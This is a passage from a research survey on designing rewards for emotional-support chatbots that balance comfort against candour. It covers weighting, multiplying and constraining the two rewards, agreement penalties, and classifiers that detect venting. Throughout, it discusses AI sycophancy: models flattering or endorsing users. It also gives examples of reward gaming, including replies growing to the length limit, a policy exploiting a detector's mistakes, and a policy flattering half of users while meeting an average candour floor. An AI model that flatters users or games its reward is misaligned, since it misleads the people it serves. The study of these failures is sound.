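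A context can also describe a person instead of a single message. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between replies as each user would. Their reward model matched 52.8% of these choices with no profile, 80.3% with the true profile, and 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 of the user's past choices. An assistant with a record of which replies someone liked might estimate their usual wishes in the same way, though a person who usually wants candour may sometimes want emotional support instead.

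These examples are synthetic, apart from the real chatbot comparisons. All of them are one turn long, and in most of the tests the researchers supplied the context in words. The results are therefore good evidence that the first error in the bound can be small, but they provide much less evidence about the second, which depends on how well a classifier can infer what the user needs.

### One reward model with instructions, or several with learned weights

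The simplest way to build a context-dependent reward is to use one reward model and tell it which standard to apply. The reward model for InternLM2, a Chinese language model from 2024, was given a different instruction before each conversation, depending on the conversation's type. Adding these instructions raised its accuracy at predicting preferences from 68.3% to 75.4% on summaries, but only from 72.5% to 73.2% on comparisons about harmlessness.

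This is still a switch inside a single model, because each conversation gets only one instruction. To turn it into weighting, a developer could score every reply under both a support instruction and a candour instruction, then combine the scores using p. The developer would need only one model, but it might blur the two standards if the instruction had too little effect on its scores.

A more ambitious approach learns the weights from preference data. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) trains several expert policies, each with its own implied reward, and a small gating network that assigns the experts weights based on the message. The weights add up to one. The method doesn't need messages to be labeled as venting or evaluation-seeking. For each comparison, it gives every expert a share based on how well that expert's reward explains the annotator's choice, and it trains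 the gating network to predict those shares from the message alone.

Suppose the gating network starts with equal weights and an annotator prefers B to A for the wedding message. Under the invented scores, the support reward gives that choice a probability of 0.45 and the candour reward gives it 0.67. The candour reward's share is then 0.67 / (0.45 + 0.67), or about 0.60, and training moves its weight for similar messages from 0.5 towards 0.60. After thousands of comparisons, the network may learn which messages make annotators favour honesty. It can also take information about the user as an input, which lets it weight the rewards differently for two people who send the same message.

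But the experts might specialise in long and short replies, or in work and family problems, rather than in comfort and candour, if that split explains the annotators' choices better. A developer who wants a support expert and a candour expert would have to train them separately first and then have the network learn only the weights.

The ranking also depends on the rule for combining the rewards. Bohne and colleagues use log(Σ w × e^r), a smooth version of taking the maximum, where w is an expert's weight and r its reward. Under this rule, B still ranks first on the invented scores at p = 0.5. If every score were ten times as large, A and C would each get about 8.3 and B only 7.6, because the rule favours a reply that is outstanding by one standard. The ordinary weighted sum would keep B well ahead, at 7.5 against 5.0 for A and 5.5 for C, so it is the better choice for a designer who wants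 weighting to protect the balanced reply.

Some evidence suggests that fixed weights reduce performance. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) blends models that each specialise in one goal, and found that the best blend differs between prompts even when the user's stated priorities stay the same. Setting the blend equal to those priorities missed up to 24.7% of the attainable benefit on a summarisation task. The paper instead uses a network that sets the blend from the model's internal state at every layer. It blends models rather than rewards, but its results suggest that even a perfect estimate of p may not be the best reward weight.

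### Criteria that change with the turn

Work on emotional support goes further and rewrites the scoring criteria themselves. Each of the turn-by-turn scoring guides in CARE, the method from *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, sets weights for three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means understanding the user's situation and helping them see it more clearly. Affective empathy means recognising and validating feelings, and proactive empathy means helping the user move forward. The reward is

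reward = w₁ × cognitive score + w₂ × affective score + w₃ × proactive score

where the weights add up to one and each score is an average over several written criteria. When a parent blamed themselves for a son's withdrawal, the guide gave affective empathy a weight of 0.45 and cognitive empathy 0.30. For a user with a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother, proactive empathy got the 0.45.

The researchers first trained the guide-writing model on 1,500 example guides. They then used about 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared, and rewarded the model when its guide scored the preferred reply higher and gave the most weight to the kind of empathy most common in that reply. After the first stage, the model favoured cognitive empathy at almost every turn. After the second, it put affective empathy first early in a conversation and cognitive empathy first from about the eighth turn. That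 order matches the common intuition that people want to be heard before they want help thinking.

Adding CARE to RLVER training nearly doubled a model's score on SentientBench, in which a simulated user's mood changes during the conversation, from 46.5 to 91.4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. On another benchmark, EMPA, the score rose from 26.1 to 95.8 under the same judge but only from 19.2 to 38.4 under GPT-5.5. A smaller DeepSeek model supplied the scores during training, which may explain part of the difference, although Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave a high score, 83.5. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology chose CARE's reply in 51.5% of the comparisons where they had a preference, and each of two competing systems' replies in about 24%.

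The most direct evidence on weighting comes from an ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time. When they kept the tailored criteria but fixed all three weights at one third, the SentientBench score fell from 91.4 to 64.2. When they kept the changing weights but used the same six criteria at every turn, it fell to 41.6. Both components helped, but adjusting the criteria helped more than adjusting the weights. A system that only adjusts a single number p to weight two fixed reward models would use only the less valuable part of the method.

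CARE also has no candour score. Cognitive empathy includes reframing how a user sees a situation, which could involve telling them they were wrong, but no criterion requires it. The simulated users' moods are also a poor measure of whether the assistant was honest with them. All three judges rated the CARE-trained model less warm but more insightful than the one trained with RLVER alone, so a reward that follows the user's changing needs does not simply make the assistant warmer.

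### Inferring what a particular user needs

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a companion chatbot and argue that people's wishes change with their health, recent events and mood, and that people describe those wishes poorly. Someone may say they like enthusiastic replies but do better with calm, practical advice when under stress. A judge therefore reads the recent conversation, infers what the user needs now and, in the same process, compares the chatbot's reply with a reference reply of middling quality. The chatbot earns the empathy reward only if its reply is better.

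The trained chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 demanding simulated conversations, while the model it started from succeeded in none. But the judge was worse at recognizing users' needs in unfamiliar material. It picked the better reply 93.3% of the time on test data like its training data, and 69.0% when a different language model had written the replies.

A conventional reward model that outputs a single score did better on both tests, at 98.0% and 78.3%, but was worse to train with. It gave higher scores to long replies, and the chatbot's answers soon grew until they reached the length limit. This did not happen with the inferring judge, although that successful run also included a reward for sounding human. High accuracy on a fixed test evidently does not guarantee that a context-sensitive reward will remain reliable when a chatbot is trained to maximise it.

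Two related systems allow a more direct comparison between fixed and personal criteria. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores every reply by the same standards: whether the assistant understood the user, whether it expressed that understanding well, and whether the user would feel supported. It subtracts a penalty for rambling, inaccuracy or flattery, as judged from a bystander's point of view. On the emotional-intelligence benchmark EQ-Bench3, a small model's score rose from 60.1 to 66.6. Without the bystander penalty, its replies became warmer but its overall score reached only 64.9.

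*From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same structure but had the judge write new criteria for each user, based on their personality and history. Across two judges and two ways of dividing the users, this beat PERM's fixed criteria by 0.10 to 0.39 points on a five-point scale. The untrained model trailed PERM by 0.25 to 0.51 points, so good general criteria accounted for a large part of the benefit. The evaluation used criteria written for each query, which probably favoured the personalised system.

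### Where weighting can fail

Anyone can read Llama 2's rule, look up which messages had a safety tag, and see why a reply got its reward. An explicit p from a classifier is almost as easy to audit, since a developer can log it and look at the messages where it seems wrong. A gating network like the one Bohne and colleagues train outputs weights without reasons, and its experts may have no meaning that a person could name. CARE's guides are in plain English and include a sentence justifying each weight, but the example guides it learned from average about 970 words, and every turn gets a new one. A reviewer can check a few closely, but not the many thousands that training uses.

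CARE's guides also make mistakes. On 166 pairs of replies kept out of training, they gave the higher score to the reply people preferred in 59.4% of cases and to the other reply in 29.1%, with ties in the rest. The policy still improved a great deal, so a noisy weight can be good enough when every option is a form of support. Mistakes do more harm when one option is to tell a person that they did nothing wrong.

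A confident but wrong estimate brings back the main fault of switching. If a user wants a judgement and the classifier gives p = 0.95, A gets 0.86 and B gets 0.71, so training favours the flattering reply, just as it would with a mistaken gate. An error does much less harm when the estimate is moderate. An estimate of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.3 still gives B the higher reward, while an estimate of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6 gives it to A. Calibration therefore matters most at the extremes, where about nine in ten messages given a p of 0.9 should come from people who are venting. Checking this requires finding out what those people wanted, and asking them may not be enough if self-reports are as unreliable as *Echo-N1* suggests.

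Even a well-calibrated p doesn't measure how bad each kind of mistake is. The formula counts a point of candour the same as a point of comfort. If a developer thinks false reassurance does more harm than a lack of comfort and doubles the candour scores, A needs a p of at least 0.88 to win, up from 0.78. If the candour scores happen to be half as spread out, perhaps because annotators disagreed more about honesty and the reward model learned smaller differences, A needs only 0.64. The way the data was collected can therefore shift the balance by accident as much as a developer would on purpose. Unlike with a candour floor, adding a constant to one model's scores does no harm here, because every reply to the message gains the same amount.

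A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Kong and colleagues describe solutions that are the best available balance between two goals but that no choice of weights selects. If B had scored 0.5 for both support and candour, neither A nor C would beat it on both, but at every value of p one of them would have a higher weighted sum. An alternative is to find each reply's larger shortfall from the best score on either quality, and reward replies more when that shortfall is smaller. If the best score on each quality is 0.9, A falls short by 0.8 on candour and C by 0.7 on support, while B, with its scores of 0.5, falls short by only 0.4 on each, so B wins when the two qualities count equally.

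Finally, p = 0.5 can mean that half the people who write such a message want only comfort and the other half want only a judgement, or that every one of them wants some of both. The formula gives the same reward in either case. In the second case, a better classifier would not improve the reply, because there is no hidden need to detect.

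## The case for rewarding comfort and candour in every reply

Switching and weighting both depend on an estimate of what the user wants. A developer can avoid that estimate by training the assistant to acknowledge the user's feelings and be honest about their conduct in every reply. The person who shouted at the wedding would get reply B whether they were venting or wanted a judgement, and that reply both comforts them and says the shouting did harm. This approach works only if a reply can comfort someone without agreeing with them, and if developers can use a reward to train an assistant to write such replies reliably.

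### Comfort and agreement in GPT-5.6's replies

Chi and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between soothing and endorsement in GPT-5.6 Luna's replies to Reddit posts, which is the best evidence that comfort and agreement can occur separately. About half the posts came from venting forums and half from advice forums. The researchers excluded posts containing words such as "venting" or "advice", so the model had to respond to what people wrote rather than to a label. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 judged 8,930 replies, recording whether each of the nine behaviours was present and, if so, rating its strength from 1 to 4.

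| Group | Behaviours | Share of replies showing each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Calling the user's feelings understandable; calming them; affirming their worth | 80–93% |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation; explaining the psychology; contradicting the user's judgement about blame | 68–85% |
| Endorse | Stating guesses about motives or outcomes as fact; agreeing about who is to blame; raising the emotional temperature | 19–40% |

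Both the friend and the therapist soothed users more than the default did, but only the friend endorsed them more. The therapist reframed more than the default, by 0.22 standard deviations, and the friend reframed less, by 0.08. The friend was 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist to present an unproven assumption as fact, and 7 points more likely to agree with the user about blame. It was no more likely to heighten the emotion, so most of its extra endorsement was calmly worded agreement.

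Some of the therapist's advantage in comfort may come from its longer replies. After the researchers adjusted for length, the friend and therapist no longer differed reliably in soothing, but the gap in endorsement grew to 0.43 standard deviations. This still supports rewarding both comfort and candour, because the therapist gave about as much comfort as the friend with much less agreement.

GPT-5.6 also treated the two kinds of post differently without any gate. Its replies to venting posts scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on soothing and 0.31 higher on endorsement than its replies to advice posts. The endorsement difference was still 0.23 after adjustment for the posts' length, topic, negative emotion and conflict. A support-only reward for venting would therefore push the model in a direction it already leans.

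However, a low Endorse score doesn't show that a reply is candid. The judges compared each reply with the user's own view of who was to blame, without assessing whether the user was right. If the person who shouted at the wedding blames themselves and the assistant answers "You didn't do anything wrong", the reply counts towards Reframe because it contradicts the user's judgement. A candour reward built directly on these scores would miss false reassurance given to people who rightly feel guilty.

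### What the rater study means for collecting labels

Anyone training a candour reward needs people or models to label the replies. In Chi and colleagues' study, the untrained readers found only 60% of the confirmed endorsement and reported endorsement in 14% of the cases where both trained annotators had found none.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies endorse the user. At those rates, majority votes would catch 180 of them, miss 120, and wrongly flag 98 of the other 700, so more than a third of the flagged replies would be false alarms.

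The same readers made the opposite mistake about comfort. They caught 86% of the cases where the trained annotators had found it, but also reported it in 41% of the cases where the annotators had found none. Both errors favour reply A, since readers tend to see comfort that isn't there and overlook agreement. Collecting more labels from similar readers would average out their random mistakes but not this bias.

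Clinical training did not ensure close agreement about endorsement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two trained annotators agreed at 0.80 about soothing but only 0.40 about endorsement. The two model judges each agreed with the average of the trained annotators' endorsement scores at about 0.65. It would therefore be reasonable to have a model score specific behaviours, such as whether the reply states someone's motives as fact, and to have several trained people check a sample. Asking only which reply is more helpful would not work, because readers rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful.

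Annotators seem to be more consistent when they answer separate questions. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators compare replies on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

### Multiplying the two scores

A developer can multiply the two scores. With the invented scores for the wedding message, A gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, B gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and C, which is blunt and offers no comfort, gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. B scores highest by a wide margin, and the developer doesn't have to estimate what the user wants.

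An equally weighted sum also selects B, but the product gives a greater reward for improving whichever quality is weaker. Raising A's candour by 0.1 doubles its reward from 0.09 to 0.18, while raising its support by 0.1 adds only 0.01. The product can also select a compromise that no weighted sum would choose. If B had scored 0.5 on both qualities, its product of 0.25 would still beat A and C.

*FACES* uses this kind of reward for emotional support. It averages three scores for how well the assistant understood the user, then multiplies the average by a score for the support strategy and a score for the final reply:

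reward = average understanding × strategy × outcome

Because every score is between 0 and 1, the reward can't exceed the lowest of the three factors, so a good grasp of the user's situation can't make up for an unhelpful reply. The researchers averaged the understanding scores because multiplying all the scores would have made training too sensitive to noise.

FACES compared multiplying the scores with taking their plain average on 1,829 replies, keeping the top quarter under each method. The average let in 11 replies whose strategy or outcome score was in the bottom quarter, and the product let in none. This result is partly built in, because the product uses the same scores that defined a failure. In a separate test, training without the multiplication made five of six automatic measures worse, most only slightly. All the scores concern support, so FACES offers no direct evidence about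 multiplying support by candour.

Multiplying the two scores also requires a meaningful zero on both scales, which the pairwise loss does not provide. Adding a constant to one model's scores can therefore change which reply wins.

| Reply | Support × candour | After adding 3 to every candour score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | **2.79** |
| B | **0.56** | 2.66 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The candour model still ranks the replies in the same order, but the flattering reply now wins. Negative scores would also be a problem, because two of them multiply to a positive reward. A developer would have to anchor both scales before multiplying the scores, for example by using ratings in which zero means the quality is absent.

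A product can still take account of what the user probably wants. If p is the probability that the user is venting, the developer can use

reward = support^p × candour^(1−p)

On the same scores, B wins when p is in the range of about 0.09 to 0.89, compared with 0.17 to 0.78 for the weighted sum. An overconfident classifier would therefore do less damage.

### Setting a floor for one reward

Instead of multiplying, a developer can maximise one reward while keeping the other above a minimum. Dai and colleagues developed a version of this for helpfulness and safety. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and set the goal as

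maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ a chosen limit

During training, the policy's reward is helpfulness minus λ times the cost. The multiplier λ rises when average cost exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is safely below it. The reward is always a weighted sum, but the weight changes with the policy's behaviour instead of staying at the developer's initial setting.

The researchers compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high or low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even moderate weights did worse than the multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53% to 2.5%. The later rounds also added new adversarial messages, so the drop was not due to the constraint alone.

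Their cost model offers a way to anchor the scale. It learned from comparisons and also from labels marking each reply as safe or harmful, so a score of zero marks the boundary between the two. A candour model could likewise learn from yes-or-no labels for whether a reply endorses conduct that deserves criticism.

For support and candour, the natural version maximises comfort while keeping candour above a floor. However, Dai and colleagues' limit applies to the average. They began with a limit on every reply but relaxed it because it was hard to enforce in training. Suppose the floor for average candour is 0.5 and the assistant can choose among A, B and C in every conversation. It gets the most comfort by giving A in 43% of conversations and B in the rest, since B's candour of 0.8 makes up for A's 0.1. The assistant would meet its target while flattering nearly half the users. Only a floor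 of 0.8 would rule A out completely. Llama 2's response-side threshold avoids this problem because it applies to each reply separately.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The most targeted option is to leave the existing reward alone and penalise unwarranted agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

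Here A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and the penalty applies only when the user is wrong.

The starting point is what they call the mean gap, the average reward of agreeing replies minus the average reward of correcting ones. When training optimises only lightly, a positive gap makes agreement more common and a negative gap makes it rarer. Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring replies count for more, and the necessary penalty is

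λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

where β is the strength of optimisation, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β·reward) over the starting policy's agreeing and correcting replies.

If scores don't vary within either group and agreeing replies score one point above correcting replies, a penalty of λ = 1 exactly cancels the lead. Now suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while half the agreeing replies score 0 and half score 2. The averages are equal, but training favours the agreeing replies that score 2, so the penalty needs to be 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 3. A developer who checked only average scores would conclude that the reward was neutral.

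This penalty is meant only to keep agreement at the starting policy's level, so reducing the sycophancy a model already has after supervised fine-tuning would take a larger penalty. Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism behind their correction but not the correction itself, although they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy.

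The penalty also requires judging whether a reply agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong, and both are hard to automate. Agreement can be as subtle as choosing which facts to mention, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Developers can check factual questions against an answer key, but for a family quarrel they would have to rely on something like the Reddit verdicts.

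Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a definition that could guide such a detector. They call a reply sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound, for instance by leaving a doubtful premise unexamined. The researchers have tried the definition on only 48 items, but a detector that followed it would rightly penalise these shifts and not warmth or empathy alone.

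*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes subtracting reward when the sentiment of a reply is too close to that of the user's message. "It hurts when a family goes silent" could lose reward for sharing the user's sadness, while a cheerful assurance that the user did nothing wrong could go unpenalised. The penalty risks producing what Pulipaka and colleagues call the paternalism trap, in which a reply keeps to the facts but seems cold or dismissive.

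### Anthropic's training on relationship guidance

The closest example from a deployed assistant is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which started from a random sample of one million conversations with Claude in March and April 2026. After keeping only unique users, Anthropic identified about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position when challenged, give only deserved praise and speak frankly.

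The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was higher for spirituality, at 38%, but relationships accounted for the most cases because those conversations were more common. Users also challenged Claude more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Across all topics, the rate of sycophancy was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure, especially when it has heard only one side.

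The company then built training data around those moments:

1. It identified the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a flood of one-sided detail.
2. It used these patterns to write synthetic conversations about relationships.
3. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave.

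Anthropic used one grader to apply one broad standard to every reply, so its method rewards support and candour together. Anthropic describes no gate and no separate rewards for the two qualities.

To test the results, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had newer models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. These conversations were deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't mean that the 25% rate in ordinary use fell to 12.5%. Many other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic makes no claim about how much the new data contributed. The study therefore shows that a developer can reduce sycophancy without a gate, but Anthropic did not report whether users found Opus 4.7 as comforting.

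### The warmth-training experiment

The main objection to rewarding comfort and candour together is that training for warmth seems to damage honesty. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while preserving their meaning. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then tested each original model and its warm version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

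The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were, on average, in different conditions.

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| No added context | 7.4 points |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 points |

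The second row matters most for emotional support because the models' accuracy fell most when users were sad. The researchers also found early evidence that warm models giving personal advice affirm users more when they shouldn't.

Several controls suggest that warmth was responsible. Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the original models or better. Adjusting for reply length barely changed the result, and four of the five warm models kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

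The persona results allow a partial reply. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to use empathetic, informal and validating language, and measured warmth by how much a reply resembled speech between people on good terms, such as friends. That style is close to the friend persona, which also increased endorsement in GPT-5.6. The therapist persona provided at least as much comfort with less endorsement, so the damage may come from a particular style of warmth. But Chi and colleagues prompted a model instead of training it, and they measured agreement, not accuracy. Their results show that a model can comfort users without endorsing them, but not that it would keep doing so if trained with a reward for comfort.

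*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes part of the explanation. Using controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the harm from this kind of fine-tuning to the change in data, and less to the warm rewriting. But it also finds that empathy-centred reinforcement learning made models more empathetic while weakening their factual recall and their honesty about beliefs. That finding supports the objection, and it comes from a method closer to the training considered here.

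None of these experiments included a candour reward, so they are strong evidence against rewarding warmth alone and much weaker evidence against rewarding both. They count at least as heavily against a switch, which would use the support reward alone in every conversation it classed as venting. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, built somewhat similar data by pairing disagreeable user messages with warm, calming replies. They were concerned that warmth training also makes models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. Whether such data protects candour remains untested.

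### People who want no assessment

Another objection would remain even if training worked perfectly. Someone may write, "I know I shouldn't have shouted. I just need to tell someone how awful this week has been." Reply B is honest and fairly kind, but it would tell them what they have already admitted when they didn't ask for an assessment.

A fourth reply, D, could say that the writer's week sounds miserable and ask how they are coping, without mentioning who was at fault. Suppose D scores 0.8 for support. It neither flatters nor assesses the writer, so a candour model that scores the honesty of an assessment might give it 0.3. The product is 0.24, far below B's 0.56. An assistant trained this way would learn to add a judgement even where nobody needed one.

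The agreement penalty has the opposite effect. If the developer starts with the support score and subtracts 0.5 for endorsement, A gets 0.4, B 0.7, C 0.2 and D 0.8. D scores highest because it endorses nothing and so loses no points. D is probably the best reply for the person who has already admitted fault.

But D also gets the highest reward when the user asks, "Was I wrong?", because the penalty applies to false agreement but not to evasion. The assistant could comfort every user without flattery and still never answer the question. To give D to the first person and B to the second, the developer needs a reward that depends on whether the user wants an assessment. An explicit question or admission makes that easy to tell, but the original wedding message contains neither.

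## Whether a classifier can tell venting from a request for judgement

When a message contains no explicit question or admission, the developer needs a classifier to estimate what the user wants. Training one requires examples labelled with what each user wanted, and the first problem is that labellers can't observe this directly.

### Where the labels could come from

A developer could label a message as venting or a request for judgement based on the forum the person posted in, an annotator's guess, the person's own statement, or the person's reaction to the reply.

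Forum choice is the easiest source of labels because Reddit has some communities for venting and others for advice, and people choose where to post. But people also use venting spaces to ask for other things. For *Understanding #vent Channels on Discord*, Oladeji, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people who posted in, answered in or moderated "vent channels" on the chat platform Discord. Some wanted only to vent, while others wanted advice or an outsider's view of whether their reaction was reasonable. A label based on the channel would count all of their posts as venting.

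In two studies, annotators largely agreed on how much support forum posts were seeking. Wang, Kraut and Levine (2015), in *Eliciting and Receiving Online Support*, had ten crowdworkers rate 1,000 opening messages on a breast cancer forum for how much emotional and informational support each sought. Reliability was 0.91 for emotional support and 0.95 for informational support, where 1 would mean that all the variation in ratings came from the messages rather than the raters. *Does Social Support Expressed in Post Titles Elicit Comments* (2020) reports nearly the same figures for three health professionals who rated post titles from forums on recovery from substance use.

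However, high agreement among annotators is weak evidence that they have understood the author. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The study scored them by F1, which combines the share of the author's emotions they found with the share of their labels that were right. On this scale from 0 to 1, people scored about 0.3 and the language models 0.40. Sharing the author's age group, gender and race raised the human score only from 0.28 to 0.32. The task was hard, with 27 emotions to choose from, and recognising an author's emotions is different from recognising what kind of reply they want.

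Posters' reactions to comments come from the right person, but they are incomplete and ambiguous. *Associations Between Support-Seekers' Cross-Community Interactions and Their Engagement with Received Comments* (Tan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 Chinese online health communities, where posters answered only about 36% of the comments they received. When they did answer, they were slightly more positive towards comments that gave more emotional support, and more willing to act on comments that gave more information. Labelling posts by how positive the poster's answers were would therefore give different results from labelling them by the poster's willingness to act.

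A developer who used thanks or continued use as the label would conclude that almost everybody wants comfort. In an alcohol recovery forum, *When support is needed* found that posters expressed more gratitude for emotional support than for other kinds. On the cancer forum, Wang and colleagues found that members who saw more emotional support stayed longer, while those who saw more informational support left slightly sooner. But someone who leaves after getting an answer may be perfectly satisfied.

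None of these labels quite matches the distinction the gate has to make. They mostly separate emotional from informational support, or venting from advice-seeking, but a person can want advice without a verdict on their conduct, or a verdict without advice. Oladeji and colleagues suggest that people who vent should say what they need, and one of their sample statements is "I'm not looking for advice, I want to know if I'm reasonable or not." A classifier trained to separate venting from advice-seeking could easily label that message as venting, and the gate would then withhold the judgement the person asked for.

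### How people write when they vent

The best evidence on language comes from the larger collection of Reddit posts behind the study by Chi and colleagues, which contains 178,858 posts by 14,040 people who had all posted in both venting and advice communities. Comparing each person's venting with their own requests for advice controls for lasting differences between people, such as a habit of swearing.

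The researchers report each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive number in the table means the feature was more common in venting.

| Feature of the language | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Signs of anger, depression, anxiety and stress | 0.56 to 0.82 |
| All-or-nothing language | 0.66 |
| Moral language | 0.30 |
| Language about conflict with others | 0.15 |
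| Language of thinking and reasoning | −0.32 |
| Tentative language | −0.34 |
| Cooperative, helpful language | −0.41 |

Single words differed more. "Hate" had a d of 1.68 and "wish" 1.22, while "should" had −1.59 and "advice" −1.97. Some of these large gaps reflect the etiquette of the forums. People who post in r/advice naturally write "advice", and the word doesn't help classify a message that lacks it.

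A difference between averages also says little about any one message. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of post, and the two kinds are equally common. The best cut-off lies halfway between the averages, and it sorts posts correctly with a probability of

accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain number of standard deviations. For all-or-nothing language, d/2 is 0.33 and the accuracy is 63%. For tentative language it is 57%, and guessing would get 50%.

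Even those figures are too high, because Chi and colleagues pooled each person's posts before comparing them. The average person wrote about 13 posts, or roughly six of each kind if they were evenly split. Averaging six posts smooths out the variation from one post to the next, which makes d larger than it would be for single posts. If all the variation were between a person's own posts, d for a single post would be 0.66/√6, or 0.27, and accuracy would fall to 55%. The true accuracy for all-or-nothing language is probably between 55% and 63%.

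A classifier can combine features. Four unrelated features with a d of 0.5 each would together have a d of √(4 × 0.5²) = 1, which gives an accuracy of 69%. Signs of anger, anxiety and stress tend to occur together, so combining them would help less. A language model that reads the whole message should do better than any classifier that only counts words, but Chi and colleagues do not report the accuracy of any classifier.

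Two smaller differences were that venting contained more moral language and more about conflict with other people. A gate that learned these cues would tend to class messages about who wronged whom as venting, even though those are the messages where an honest assessment of conduct would add the most. The distress cues have a similar drawback, because a person can be very upset and still want to know whether they did something wrong.

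### What existing classifiers achieve

Researchers have built several classifiers for related tasks, mostly on health forums. Tan and colleagues had three people label 1,000 posts by whether each sought a small, medium or large amount of emotional support, and likewise for informational support. They trained versions of BERT, a language model often used for sorting text, to predict the labels. Accuracy was 79% for emotional support and 74% for informational support. The test set had only about 200 posts, so each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

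Reported performance is higher on a simpler yes-or-no task. *Effects of Online Self-Disclosure on Social Feedback During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) describes an earlier neural network, trained on 2,300 labelled posts, that was 86% accurate at identifying posts seeking information. *A Comparative Analysis of Peer Support* (2026) reports 83% for sorting messages into emotional support, informational support and companionship, but its categories describe the support members exchanged, not what anyone had asked for.

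These results are respectable, and they all measure agreement with annotators. Suppose the annotators' labels match what the author wanted 80% of the time, the classifier matches the annotators 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The classifier then matches the author when neither error occurs or both do, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Prediction is harder when researchers know the user's real goal because they wrote it into a simulated user's instructions. In the training conversations of Zhang and colleagues, the goal could be predicted from the opening message with a balanced accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

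In the cancer forum ratings that Wang and colleagues collected, outsiders' judgements of whether a writer wanted information correlated at 0.88 with asking a question, and their judgements of whether a writer wanted emotional support correlated at 0.79 with disclosing negative emotions. The two cues were almost unrelated (0.06), so a message can easily contain both or neither. The message about shouting at a sister's wedding contains distress but no question. Annotators would probably label it as a search for comfort, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn to do the same, whatever the writer wanted.

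A message can seek both emotional support and information. The correlation between seeking one and seeking the other was only −0.28, whereas it would be close to −1 if they were strict alternatives. *The Role of Emotions in Informational Support Question-Response Pairs* (2024) also argues against treating the two kinds of support as mutually exclusive, and reports that newer members of health communities tend to seek information while established members more often seek emotional support. A gate or a single probability p therefore misdescribes many messages even when its training labels are accurate. Two separate estimates, one for each wish, would fit the data better.

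### Asking a language model what the user wants

Instead of training a classifier, a developer could ask a capable language model whether a user is venting or wants judgement. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer questions about users in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They suspected that assistants flatter users partly because they wrongly treat those users as looking for reassurance. They use "assumption" to mean what a model outputs when asked about the user, and don't claim that models hold beliefs.

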